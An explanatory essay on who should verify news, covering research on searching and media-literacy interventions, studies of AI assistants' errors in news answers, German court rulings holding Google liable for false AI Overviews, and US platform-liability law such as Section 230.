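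Aslett and colleagues attribute this to the search results. In the fifth experiment, they used a browser extension to record people's Google results and rated the sites with NewsGuard, a service whose journalists score news sites for reliability. When people searched about a true article, 15% saw at least one unreliable news site in the results, compared with 38% when they searched about a false one. Searching clearly raised belief in false articles among people whose results included a good share of unreliable sites, but it had no effect among those who saw only very reliable ones. They point out that this comparison doesn't prove the results caused the difference, because people who type different queries may differ in other ways.

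The wording of the query mattered a great deal. About 9% of queries consisted of the article's own headline or web address, and 77% of these brought up at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. This is partly because such a query finds the original article, but the gap remained large (57% to 18%) after the researchers removed the original from the results. People with less digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". No query with the word "famine" alone returned an unreliable site, while 63% of those with "engineered famine" did. Researchers call this a data void, a phrase or subject on which unreliable sites have published a lot and reliable ones almost nothing. Newspapers have no reason to write about an engineered famine that isn't happening, so a reader who searches for the phrase mostly finds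 people who believe in it.

The experiments are limited because Google has changed since the last one in 2021, and because participants were completing a survey rather than following up their own doubts. In the first experiment, the effect was not significant when people rated articles on a seven-point scale instead of choosing between categories. Still, five experiments on different articles found effects in the same direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

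A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite. Its 104 participants rated misleading videos about the pandemic before and after searching online, and their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had not found the videos very credible to begin with, so they may have looked for reasons to reject them. Reliable material on covid was also plentiful once health agencies and newspapers had answered the best-known claims. People had much less of it to find in Aslett and colleagues' covid experiment, which took place in June 2020 and used articles less than three days old.

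### Lessons, tips and prompts

People are quite good at telling true headlines from false ones when someone asks them to. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of 303 results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that participants rated true items as more accurate than false ones by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap by the standards of psychology. If the ratings formed two ordinary bell curves that far apart, a randomly chosen true item would be rated higher than a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time. Participants were also slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. The meta-analysis suggests that people who fall for false stories often lack motivation rather than skill.

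These experiments may overstate how well readers spot false news. Their false items were mostly claims that fact-checkers had already picked out, and many such claims sound unlikely. A reader can instinctively reject a story about a pope endorsing a presidential candidate, but a false report that a hospital is closing its emergency ward is harder to dismiss because such closures do happen. Readers who judge a story only by how plausible it sounds have not verified it, and they will accept a false story that sounds plausible.

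Lateral reading, a method close to what journalists do, means leaving a page to look up what others say about its source. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University identified the habit by watching professional fact-checkers at work. Historians and students were more likely to stay on the page and be deceived by its polished design. In a later trial with 499 American high school students, those who had six lessons in the method improved more than those who had their usual classes. In a 2022 study by Ryan Moore and Jeffrey Hancock, older adults took a course that taught similar methods. The share of headlines they judged correctly rose from 64% to 85%, while a comparison group went from 55% to 57%. However, the people in the course had chosen to take it, so they may have been unusually keen to learn.

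Lateral reading looks like the searching that Aslett and colleagues studied, and Nieman Lab described their finding as a challenge to teachers who tell people to open new tabs and look for confirmation. The two practices probably differ in what people type. Searching for "engineered famine" leads to more sites with the same story, while searching for the name of the site that published it may show that the site has a history of making up stories. No single experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of query directly.

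The amount of teaching seems to matter too. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an hour-long, in-person media literacy session in India that did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. A 2025 study by Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues had better results with more than 13,500 teenagers in the Indian state of Bihar, who took a series of classes over several weeks. Four months later, they were still better at telling true from false information. Schools can offer such classes to their pupils, but most people who read news on their phones left school long ago.

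In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues found that Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to distinguish mainstream from false headlines by 26.5%, and some of the gain was still measurable several weeks later. In a highly educated Indian sample, the improvement was 17.5% and did not last. The tips had no effect in a mostly rural part of northern India.

Tips can also make people doubt true news. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts with literacy tips, fact-checks or news coverage about misinformation. In the United States and Poland, almost all of these interventions lowered belief in false claims, but also in true ones. In Hong Kong the effects were not significant. Milder versions the researchers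 designed, including tips on spotting bias instead of fakes, did no better. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both effects had disappeared.

True stories greatly outnumber false ones, so even a small loss of belief in true stories adds up. Suppose a reader sees 95 true stories and five false ones in a week, and the tips make the reader disbelieve an extra 10% of the false ones and an extra 2% of the true ones. On average, the reader rejects 0.5 more false stories and about two more true ones. This may still be worthwhile, depending on the stories, for example if the false ones are about a medicine and the true ones are about football.

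Advice on spotting false news lowers belief in true stories most when it fits them as well as false ones. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, tips for judging cancer news lowered belief in accurate and inaccurate stories alike, so people were no better at telling them apart. The tips warned about research too early to be useful, and many of the accurate headlines were about promising early research. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, people who got specific tips for recognising AI-made images distinguished them from real news better than people who got general advice, and those who remembered more of the tips did best. But image generators keep improving, so advice about today's telltale flaws won't work for long.

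Some of the added scepticism may come from the experiments themselves. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, suggests that people may become more doubtful when a study shows them too many false items. This is a fair objection to much of this research, in which half the items are false, because few real feeds contain that many.

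The statement also covers prebunking, or inoculation, which means warning people about manipulation techniques before they meet them. In a field test on YouTube, short video advertisements about these techniques made viewers about 5% better at recognising them within a day. The effects of such games and messages can last for weeks, according to Jaidka and colleagues, and another meta-analysis cited in the statement found that these methods improve discernment overall. But people have to choose to play a game or watch a video to the end, and few studies have tested these methods outside the laboratory. Readers who recognise an emotional appeal in a story about the hospital closing also still have to check whether the story is true.

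Accuracy prompts require less of readers than tips do. A platform asks people to consider whether a headline is accurate, which gets them thinking about accuracy when they next decide what to share. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 of their own experiments, with 26,863 participants in total, and found that prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10% compared with the control group, with little effect on true ones. Prompts therefore avoid the worst side effect of tips, at least for sharing. But each prompt works only in the moment, so a platform would have to keep repeating them, and people learn to ignore messages they see every day.

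### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot could cut the three minutes to a few seconds, but early results were poor. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues in which ChatGPT 3.5 judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. It identified 90% of the false headlines, but it called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%. In their 2024 paper, DeVerna and colleagues reported that seeing the chatbot's answers did not improve people's judgment overall, and that people believed true headlines less when it wrongly called them false. Current assistants very likely do much better, since that model is several generations old and could not search the web, but the finding that people followed the chatbot when it was wrong still matters.

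People also followed a better model when it was right. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs almost immune to evidence. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 99.2% of them true.

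Almost no participant could have done the same during the conversation. *Just the Facts* (2026), a newer study of such dialogues, counted an average of 27.6 claims in each conversation about a false or mostly false belief. About 40% of these, or 11 per conversation, were specific factual claims. At three minutes each, a user would need over half an hour to check them. An AI model also rated some of the beliefs that people brought to the chatbot as plausible or mostly true (7.5% in one sample and 10.4% in the other), so a chatbot that argued against all of them would sometimes talk people out of a correct belief.

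Conspiracy theories about famous events are also the easiest case, because investigators and reporters have spent years publishing evidence about them. Jaidka and colleagues tested people on genuine photographs with false captions, which are closer to what turns up in a feed. One caption presented a 2020 picture of a pro-Trump parade in Amish Ohio as evidence that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. The researchers gave people in the United States, India and Singapore either links to sources, a written fact-check, or a conversation with a chatbot that took them through the picture, the source and the evidence before giving a verdict. A control group got no help.

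Among roughly 2,200 people in the main analysis, the chatbot improved discernment by 0.097 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. The list of links and the written fact-check had no measurable effect on discernment. All three made people slightly less willing to share false items, by between 0.11 and 0.12 standard deviations.

A week later, participants judged items without help, and the chatbot group's advantage had disappeared. Its score had dropped relative to the control group's, most clearly in India and Singapore. Jaidka and colleagues think people had come to trust the chatbot's verdict without practising the method. Their evidence that the chatbot did harm is weak, because the drop across all three countries was not statistically significant, and the significant results in India and Singapore each come from one of several ways of making the comparison. The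 evidence that the benefit did not last is more convincing because other studies agree. In a month-long trial with 67 people, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI system made people more accurate while they had access to it. Four weeks later, participants did worse without it than they had at the start, according to Jaidka and colleagues' summary.

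One conversation from that trial suggests why. A participant doubted a genuine news photograph of people voting in Kyrgyzstan. The AI system explained the country's politics and election procedures, and the participant became 100% confident that the item was real. That was correct, but a description of Kyrgyz elections could not establish where the photograph came from, and the participant could have become just as confident in a false caption on the same picture.

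### Whom the public holds responsible

In polls on who should deal with false news, the public has seldom ranked itself first. In Pew's 2019 survey, 53% of Americans said the news media had the most responsibility for reducing made-up news, 20% said the public, 12% the government and 9% technology companies. A 2018 Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission let people choose more than one answer. Journalists came first with 45%, followed by national authorities with 39%, while 32% chose citizens themselves and 26% social networks. In the Reuters Institute's 2018 survey, which asked about each group separately, 75% said publishers should do more to separate what is real from what is fake online, and 71% said the same of technology companies.

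Question wording explains much of the difference. People mostly pick the news media when they can name only one group, but they hold platforms responsible almost as often as the media when they can judge each group separately. All three surveys are seven or eight years old, so they were done before people got news from AI assistants and before Meta ended its American fact-checking programme.

Newer surveys tend to measure whom people blame for the problem. In *Digital News Report 2025* (Newman, Ross Arguedas and colleagues, 2025), respondents named online influencers and national politicians as the biggest threats, at 47% each, according to an excerpt in CommBox, an online document library. In the United States, 57% named politicians. People can blame politicians for a false story and still, like Pew's respondents, expect a newspaper to check it. None of these surveys covered who should verify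 a story before people see it, and none could settle whether readers have a moral duty to check.

### Finding a check that somebody else has made

Readers check news best when reliable evidence already exists, they can find it easily, and they have a reason to look. Under those conditions, a reader can reject many false stories in a minute or two, and more with good teaching or a good chatbot. But the people in nearly all these experiments were answering a researcher's question, which nobody asks in an ordinary feed. A few readers also have direct knowledge of a story. A nurse knows whether her hospital ward is closing, and her comment may be more useful than any search if the ranking shows her the rumour and shows her comment to others.

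A rumour is hardest to check on its first evening. The newspaper has not called the hospital yet, and a search for the words of the post finds copies of it. A chatbot that searches the web finds the same copies, or nothing. A careful reader can only wait and not share the post. Once the newspaper has called the hospital and published the answer, the same search takes half a minute and will probably give the right result. By then, though, most of the people who will ever see the rumour may have already seen it.

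## AI assistants that answer news questions in their own words

Someone who sees the hospital rumour can ask an AI assistant about it and get a few paragraphs back within seconds. A feed would have shown them the rumour, or the newspaper's report, as its author wrote it. The assistant writes new text, usually drawing on several web pages. No editor has read that text, and the next person to ask may get different wording. A company that runs an assistant therefore does more than a gatekeeper, because its software writes the report as well as choosing the sources.

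### From the question to the citation

An assistant with web access usually works in five steps. It interprets the question and turns it into search queries, retrieves pages, selects passages from them, writes an answer based on those passages, and attaches links. An error at any step can carry through to the end. If each step went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would go right in about 77% of answers (0.95 to the fifth power).

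Suppose a user asks why the hospital is closing its emergency ward. The question presupposes the rumour, and a model that treats it as true will search for reasons for the closure. The model may also answer without searching, from training data that predate the rumour. If it does search on the first evening, it will mostly find copies of the rumour. Even later, it may be unable to read the newspaper's report, since many publishers block AI companies' software or charge for access.

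The assistant's software selects the passages that best match the query. A passage saying that a hospital may close can leave out the date at the top of the page or the hospital's denial further down. When writing the answer, the model can change "may close" to "will close" or confuse the hospital with one of the same name in another city. The link after a sentence may also lead to a page that doesn't support it.

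Faulty links were common in early 2025, when Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools. They gave each tool excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong, and over half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken addresses.

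Several of these failures can occur in one answer. In June 2025, Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. The question was part of *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Gemini's answer relied on a Radio France comedy segment, including a lewd joke, presented it as serious reporting and altered a quotation from it. The answer linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of this material. For a claim about Musk's appeal to extremists, it referred to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article, so most readers could not have traced the claim further.

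### Who gets news from chatbots

According to the Reuters Institute, the share of people who use AI chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and it is 16% among under-35s. Of the 48 markets surveyed, the United Kingdom has the lowest weekly use, at 4%, while use in South Korea doubled over the year to 14%. Chatbots mostly supplement other sources, and only 1% of respondents in the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) call AI their main source of news. Their users tend to be people who already follow the news closely.

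Across 45 markets, 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask them follow-up questions, the most common use. About a third use them to get the latest news, and about a third to judge whether a source is reliable. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from AI, compared with 17% of everyone else. Good experiences may have increased users' trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more willing to try chatbots.

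These figures cover only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, not AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results. Google mostly keeps hard news out of these summaries. In the Reuters Institute's British examples, a search for the latest on the war in Iran brought up reporting by news organisations, while a background question about the war could produce an overview. Keeping hard news out is sensible, because a summary of a fast-moving story can be out of date within the hour. But background answers can be wrong too, and Google can change the policy at any time.

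### The test by 22 broadcasters

The EBU study is the broadest test of how assistants handle news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added to the broadcasters' reporting.

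| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| **All four** | **45%** | **31%** |

Gemini raised the averages considerably. Among the other three assistants, about 34% of answers had a significant issue and about 18% had a significant problem with sourcing. Across all four, 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, which the EBU (2025) says included invented details and outdated information, and 14% lacked important context.

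The 20% figure is closest to what most people would call getting the news wrong. A "significant issue" could also be a missing link, and the journalists seem to have been strict, since they found significant issues other than sourcing in 18% of the answers to "Is Türkiye in the EU?" They also knew which assistant they were rating, and their employers want more control over how AI companies use their work. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would add and which gave the assistants more chances to misattribute material. The study did not include summaries written by people, so it can't show how much worse the assistants were than a hurried sub-editor.

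As might be expected, assistants did worst on fast-changing stories and on complicated ones such as why the United States had bombed Yemen, and best on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions about local issues. A careful reporter who could not confirm the Myanmar death toll would say so, but an assistant that nearly always answers will sometimes give an answer it has no basis for.

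Companies have since replaced the models in this test, so its percentages are a poor guide to what assistants do now. Assistants were already improving: for the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. But the problem persisted in 2026. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026), published in June, mentions a recent study in which AI Overviews were regularly wrong and contained facts that the cited sources did not support. German courts have also dealt with two sets of false answers from this year. These cases show that Google's software still confuses one company or person with another, but they don't show how often.

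### How often people open the links

An AI company that attaches links to its answers leaves readers to check those answers against the sources. In the Reuters Institute survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, about the same as for search (44%) and somewhat more than for social media (36%). Only about 9% of people in the markets that got this question use chatbots for news, so those who said they always or often click through are 4% of all respondents.

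Browsing records suggest that people rarely open the sources cited in an AI summary. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that when a Google results page had an AI summary, users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The rates for news may differ, because Pew looked at searches of every kind and Google may show summaries mainly for questions that can be answered in a sentence or two. People may also behave differently in a chatbot. But if the 1% rate held for news, a false summary that appeared 100,000 times would lead to about 1,000 visits to its sources, and some of those visitors would only want to read more, not to check the summary.

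People who click through from a chatbot are more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify the story or learn about the source. That fits with the low trust in chatbots in some countries, such as the United Kingdom, where only 6% of people trust chatbot answers about news, according to the Reuters Institute. However, in a BBC survey cited by the EBU, just over a third of British adults completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information. The difference is too large to be chance. Many people who are wary of AI as a source of news would probably still accept its summary of a document, even though news summaries go wrong in the same ways.

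Fewer clicks also mean less money for the newsrooms that the assistants depend on. Google's search traffic to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, according to a Reuters Institute report citing the analytics company Chartbeat. AI summaries are a likely cause, though the data don't separate their effect from that of other changes to search. If a local paper closes for lack of readers, assistants have one fewer source that might have checked a story, for example by calling a hospital.

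### False alerts under the BBC's name

Readers may blame the publisher when an AI summary is wrong. In the BBC's research, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. In December 2024, iPhone users received a notification under the BBC's name falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. Apple's software had condensed several BBC alerts into one line. In January, another summary announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he had played the final.

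After the BBC complained, Apple promised an update to make clearer when its software had written a summary. The update would have shown people who was responsible for errors, but it would not have made the summaries more accurate. On 16 January 2025 Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps. It restored the summaries later that year, with a warning that they could change the meaning of a headline.

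Apple's software introduced the mistakes while shortening correct alerts from a professional newsroom, a task that required no searching. Better sources therefore can't prevent every error, and someone has to check the new text as well.

### The Munich judgment

The BBC could complain to Apple with some confidence that the company would listen, but two German publishers had to sue over Google's AI Overviews. One runs twelve book and magazine imprints and an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The resulting AI Overview, reproduced in the official text of the judgment (LG München I, 2026), began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed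 subscription traps, demands for money customers had already paid, unanswered letters and frequent name changes, and it advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. An overview six days later added unexpected bills after phone calls that many customers could not remember.

Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different company. The warning did not mention either publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers with that company. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Other overviews eventually replaced the false ones, and some of the replacements warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious firm.

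On 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for what it links to only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure, from the "Yes" at the start to the advice at the end, and above all because it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the software, and only Google could influence how it worked. Because the overview was Google's own statement, the company could not rely on the hosting exemption, which protects services that store other people's material.

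Google cited a 2018 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that search engines don't have to check the pages they list. The court had reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote those pages. The Munich judges replied that links alone make the internet usable, so an overview is a convenience. They added that Google can check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it came from. This second point is the most useful part of the ruling for deciding who should verify AI answers, because Google can make that comparison before anyone reads the overview, while publishers can only complain afterwards.

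At the hearing, Google argued that users can check an overview through its links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users may be able to check, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research could refute it. German courts already apply this rule to magazine covers, because many people read only the cover. An overview can also be understood on its own, and the ones in this case gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its claimed usefulness if users had to check every link. Pew's figures support the comparison with magazine covers, since hardly anyone in its data opened a link in a summary. A prominent warning might weaken one part of this reasoning, but Google would still be promoting a feature as time-saving while expecting users to check it themselves.

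The judges did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained. But they refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had not made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious errors, people harmed by less obvious ones would have nobody to hold responsible.

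The publishers lost on two points. They had not disproved the claim that they worked with a certain debt collection agency. The judges also refused to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions in a dubious way, saying that neither overview contained it. But the first overview, as the official text reproduces it, ends by warning readers dealing with the shop about a known scam that sells subscriptions in just that way.

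This order was preliminary and awarded no damages. Like libel law, its reasoning helps only when a false overview harms an identifiable person or business.

### The appeal and the other German rulings

Google called the mistakes "specific and narrow errors" and said it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No appeal decision seems to have appeared so far. Under German procedure, preliminary injunction cases can't go to the Federal Court of Justice, so a final answer will have to come from another case. It could come from a case in Hamm, where judges ruled in May under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, takes this and other recent decisions as a sign that German courts are converging on the Munich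 view.

A Berlin court reached a different result four days after the Munich judgment. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries, partly because users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. The two rulings applied different laws, so they don't directly contradict each other. The Berlin reasoning is persuasive when a summary faithfully repeats what a website says, but much weaker when the summary makes a claim that no website contains.

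A court in Aachen followed Munich in September. A doctor had learned from a colleague that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches at greater length, attributed to him a suspension from work, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes that belonged to another former professor. He wrote to Google the same day, but Google told him it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter didn't change that. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the judges found that Google could easily have checked, since its own AI would have recognised the error if Google had shown it the doctor's objections. That assumes the software could catch its own mistake, but Google had not tried this. The doctor got his court order less than four weeks after he first heard of the problem.

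### Language models in the newsroom

Publishers also use language models. The Reuters Institute reports that over the past year news organisations have adopted generative AI in much of their newsgathering and production, generally with the rule that a person stays involved. The model may still influence that person's judgment. A reporter who has a model summarise a 400-page council budget may never learn of an item the summary left out that should have been the story. A model that suggests headlines or opening lines also influences which fact comes first, as Mr. Gates did when he chose what went at the top of the page.

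A writing assistant's suggestions can change the writer's opinions too. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant that favored one side were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. The participants were not journalists, and a reporter who has spent weeks on a story is probably harder to sway than someone writing a short post for a study.

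When a mistake gets into print, it can be hard to say who should have caught it. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made sections to newspapers, and admitted he had not checked the results. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom had neither produced nor approved the section. Nobody at either company had looked up the titles before the paper printed them under its own name.

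## When the law holds a platform liable for what it ranks

The *Sun-Times* had to answer for its reading list because it had printed it, but a platform is usually not liable when its software puts a false post into 100,000 feeds. It is protected by a 1996 American law and a 2000 European one, both written when online services mostly stored what users posted and listed it in order. Judges now have to decide whether these laws also protect platforms whose software picks what each user sees. In June 2026 the European Union's highest court ruled that the European protection sometimes does not apply, while American courts disagree with one another.

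### One false post and three possible defendants

Suppose Anna Berg runs the finances of the hospital in the rumour. An anonymous account posts her photograph and falsely claims that she has stolen from the emergency ward's budget. Without ranking, only about forty people would have seen the post, but it draws furious comments, and the feed shows it to 100,000, including her employer and neighbours. On these figures, ranking is responsible for about 99,960 of the views. *The Algorithm, Singular* (Hof, 2026) uses the same numbers for a similar case.

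Berg can sue the author for libel. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove that the author was at least careless about the truth, which should be easy if the author made the story up. Finding the author is harder, because although Berg can ask a court to order the platform to hand over what it knows about the account, this takes time and may produce only a throwaway email address. The author may also live abroad or have no money.

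If a newspaper printed the accusation, she could sue the paper too. Attributing the claim to "a post on social media" would be a poor defence. A reporter who accused her of theft on the word of an anonymous account, without calling her, would have been careless by almost any standard. The paper would be easy to find and probably insured, so she could expect a correction and some money.

The platform is easier to find than the post's author and has more money than the newspaper, and its software showed the post to nearly everyone who saw it. What Berg can get from the platform depends mainly on where she sues.

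### From Cubby to Section 230

American libel law has long been more lenient with bookshops, libraries and newsstands than with publishers. These distributors are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that something they carried was defamatory, because no bookseller can read every book in the shop. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York applied this rule to an online service. CompuServe carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism that another company wrote and uploaded. The makers of a rival publication sued CompuServe over the newsletter's remarks about them. CompuServe won because it had no chance to review the newsletter before it appeared and no reason to know about the remarks.

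Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York state judge held another online service to the stricter standard for publishers. An anonymous user had written on Prodigy's finance board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president had committed fraud. Prodigy promoted itself as a family service. It had rules about what users could post, software that screened out offensive words, and board leaders who could delete messages. The judge decided that Prodigy had chosen to exercise editorial control and had to accept a publisher's liability with it. (Stratton Oakmont was the firm in *The Wolf of Wall Street*, and its president later went to prison for fraud.)

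After these two rulings, a service faced less legal risk if it checked nothing. Prodigy's users posted about 60,000 messages a day, and by deleting a few of them the company had become legally responsible for all the ones it missed.

Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its main sentence bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Another provision protects services that remove material in good faith. Section 230 does not protect people from liability for their own posts. A newspaper can likewise be liable for an article on its website, but not for readers' comments below it.

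In the leading case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the court interpreted the law very broadly. Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with jokes about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's number. Zeran knew nothing about it. He ran a business from home and could not change his number, and within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, which removed the advertisement, but new ones kept appearing.

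In Zeran v. AOL, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 bars lawsuits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content. Zeran argued that AOL was at least a distributor and became liable once he had told it about the posts. The court held that distributor liability was just a form of publisher liability. It reasoned that a service facing such liability would have to either investigate every complaint or delete whatever anyone complained about.

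Other courts adopted this reading, which leaves Berg with less legal recourse than she would have had under *Cubby*. Even if she sent the platform the hospital's audited accounts and the company ignored them and kept recommending the post, she would have no claim for damages in most American courts. The judges in *Zeran* were right that people would abuse a complaints system, since a dishonest finance director could just as easily use one to suppress an accurate report. But the ruling also removed any legal reason for the company to read the accounts.

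### Whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech

AOL's bulletin board did not select messages for each reader, but when people sued over recommendations, most appeals courts decided that these were editorial functions too. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives argued that Facebook's software had helped the group reach supporters. The Second Circuit replied that publishers have always arranged material and matched it to audiences. The Fourth Circuit said much the same in 2025 about Facebook's alleged part in radicalising the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The Supreme Court heard a case on the question in 2023 but declined to answer it (Johnson, 2026, *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*).

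A year later, the Supreme Court discussed ranking in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The justices sent both states' cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, as a newspaper does when it chooses which articles to run. The First Amendment protects that expression from the government, so a state can't order Facebook to rearrange its main feed to achieve what the state considers a better balance of views.

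In a footnote, the majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online, without regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered in a separate opinion whether a company is expressing anything if its software just shows users what it predicts they will like.

Eight weeks after *Moody*, the Third Circuit used that ruling against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died in 2021 after trying a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok recommended to her. Her mother sued, and a lower court dismissed the case under Section 230. The appeals judges reversed most of that decision. They reasoned that if choosing and promoting videos is TikTok's own expression, Section 230 does not bar a suit over the recommendation, because it covers only information that somebody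 else provided. They suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video herself.

### Claiming both protections

Platforms want to rely on *Moody* when a state tells them how to rank and on Section 230 when someone sues over what they ranked. In 2025 a New York appeals court described their position as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", because a recommendation is either an editorial function covered by Section 230 or the platform's own speech, protected by the First Amendment. The court accepted this result and dismissed the case over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo.

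The two claims are compatible. A newspaper editor's choice of which readers' letters to print is the editor's expression, but the words are still the readers'. Libel law makes the newspaper liable for those words anyway, and Congress was free to set a more lenient rule for online services. When the platform recommends the post about Berg, it at most tells users that they may want to see it. The accusation of theft came entirely from the anonymous author, which is the situation the text of Section 230 describes. *Anderson* moves too quickly from treating a selection as TikTok's expression to concluding that the selected video is no longer somebody else's information.

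But the New York court overstated how much the First Amendment would protect a platform without Section 230. Newspapers have the full protection of the First Amendment and still pay libel damages. If other courts followed *Anderson* in libel cases, Berg would be in roughly the position of someone suing a newspaper and would have to prove that the company was at fault. Nobody at the company had heard of the post before she complained. A jury might find it careless to build a feed that spreads accusations of crime without any check, but failing to read one post among hundreds of millions is a weak basis for blame. Her case would be much stronger if the company had received the accounts and kept recommending the post. In practice, the rule she faced under *Anderson* might be close to the old one in *Cubby*.

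The footnote in *Moody* complicates platforms' defenses because the amount of editorial judgment in a feed affects both their First Amendment claim and their Section 230 immunity. A company that ranks purely by predicted engagement has a weaker First Amendment claim, but it can argue against the reasoning in *Anderson* that its feed carries no message of its own. Adding ratings of source quality strengthens the First Amendment claim, but may make the company easier to sue in the Third Circuit for what it recommends. Prodigy faced the same problem in 1995, when it lost the lighter liability standard because it had tried to supervise its message boards.

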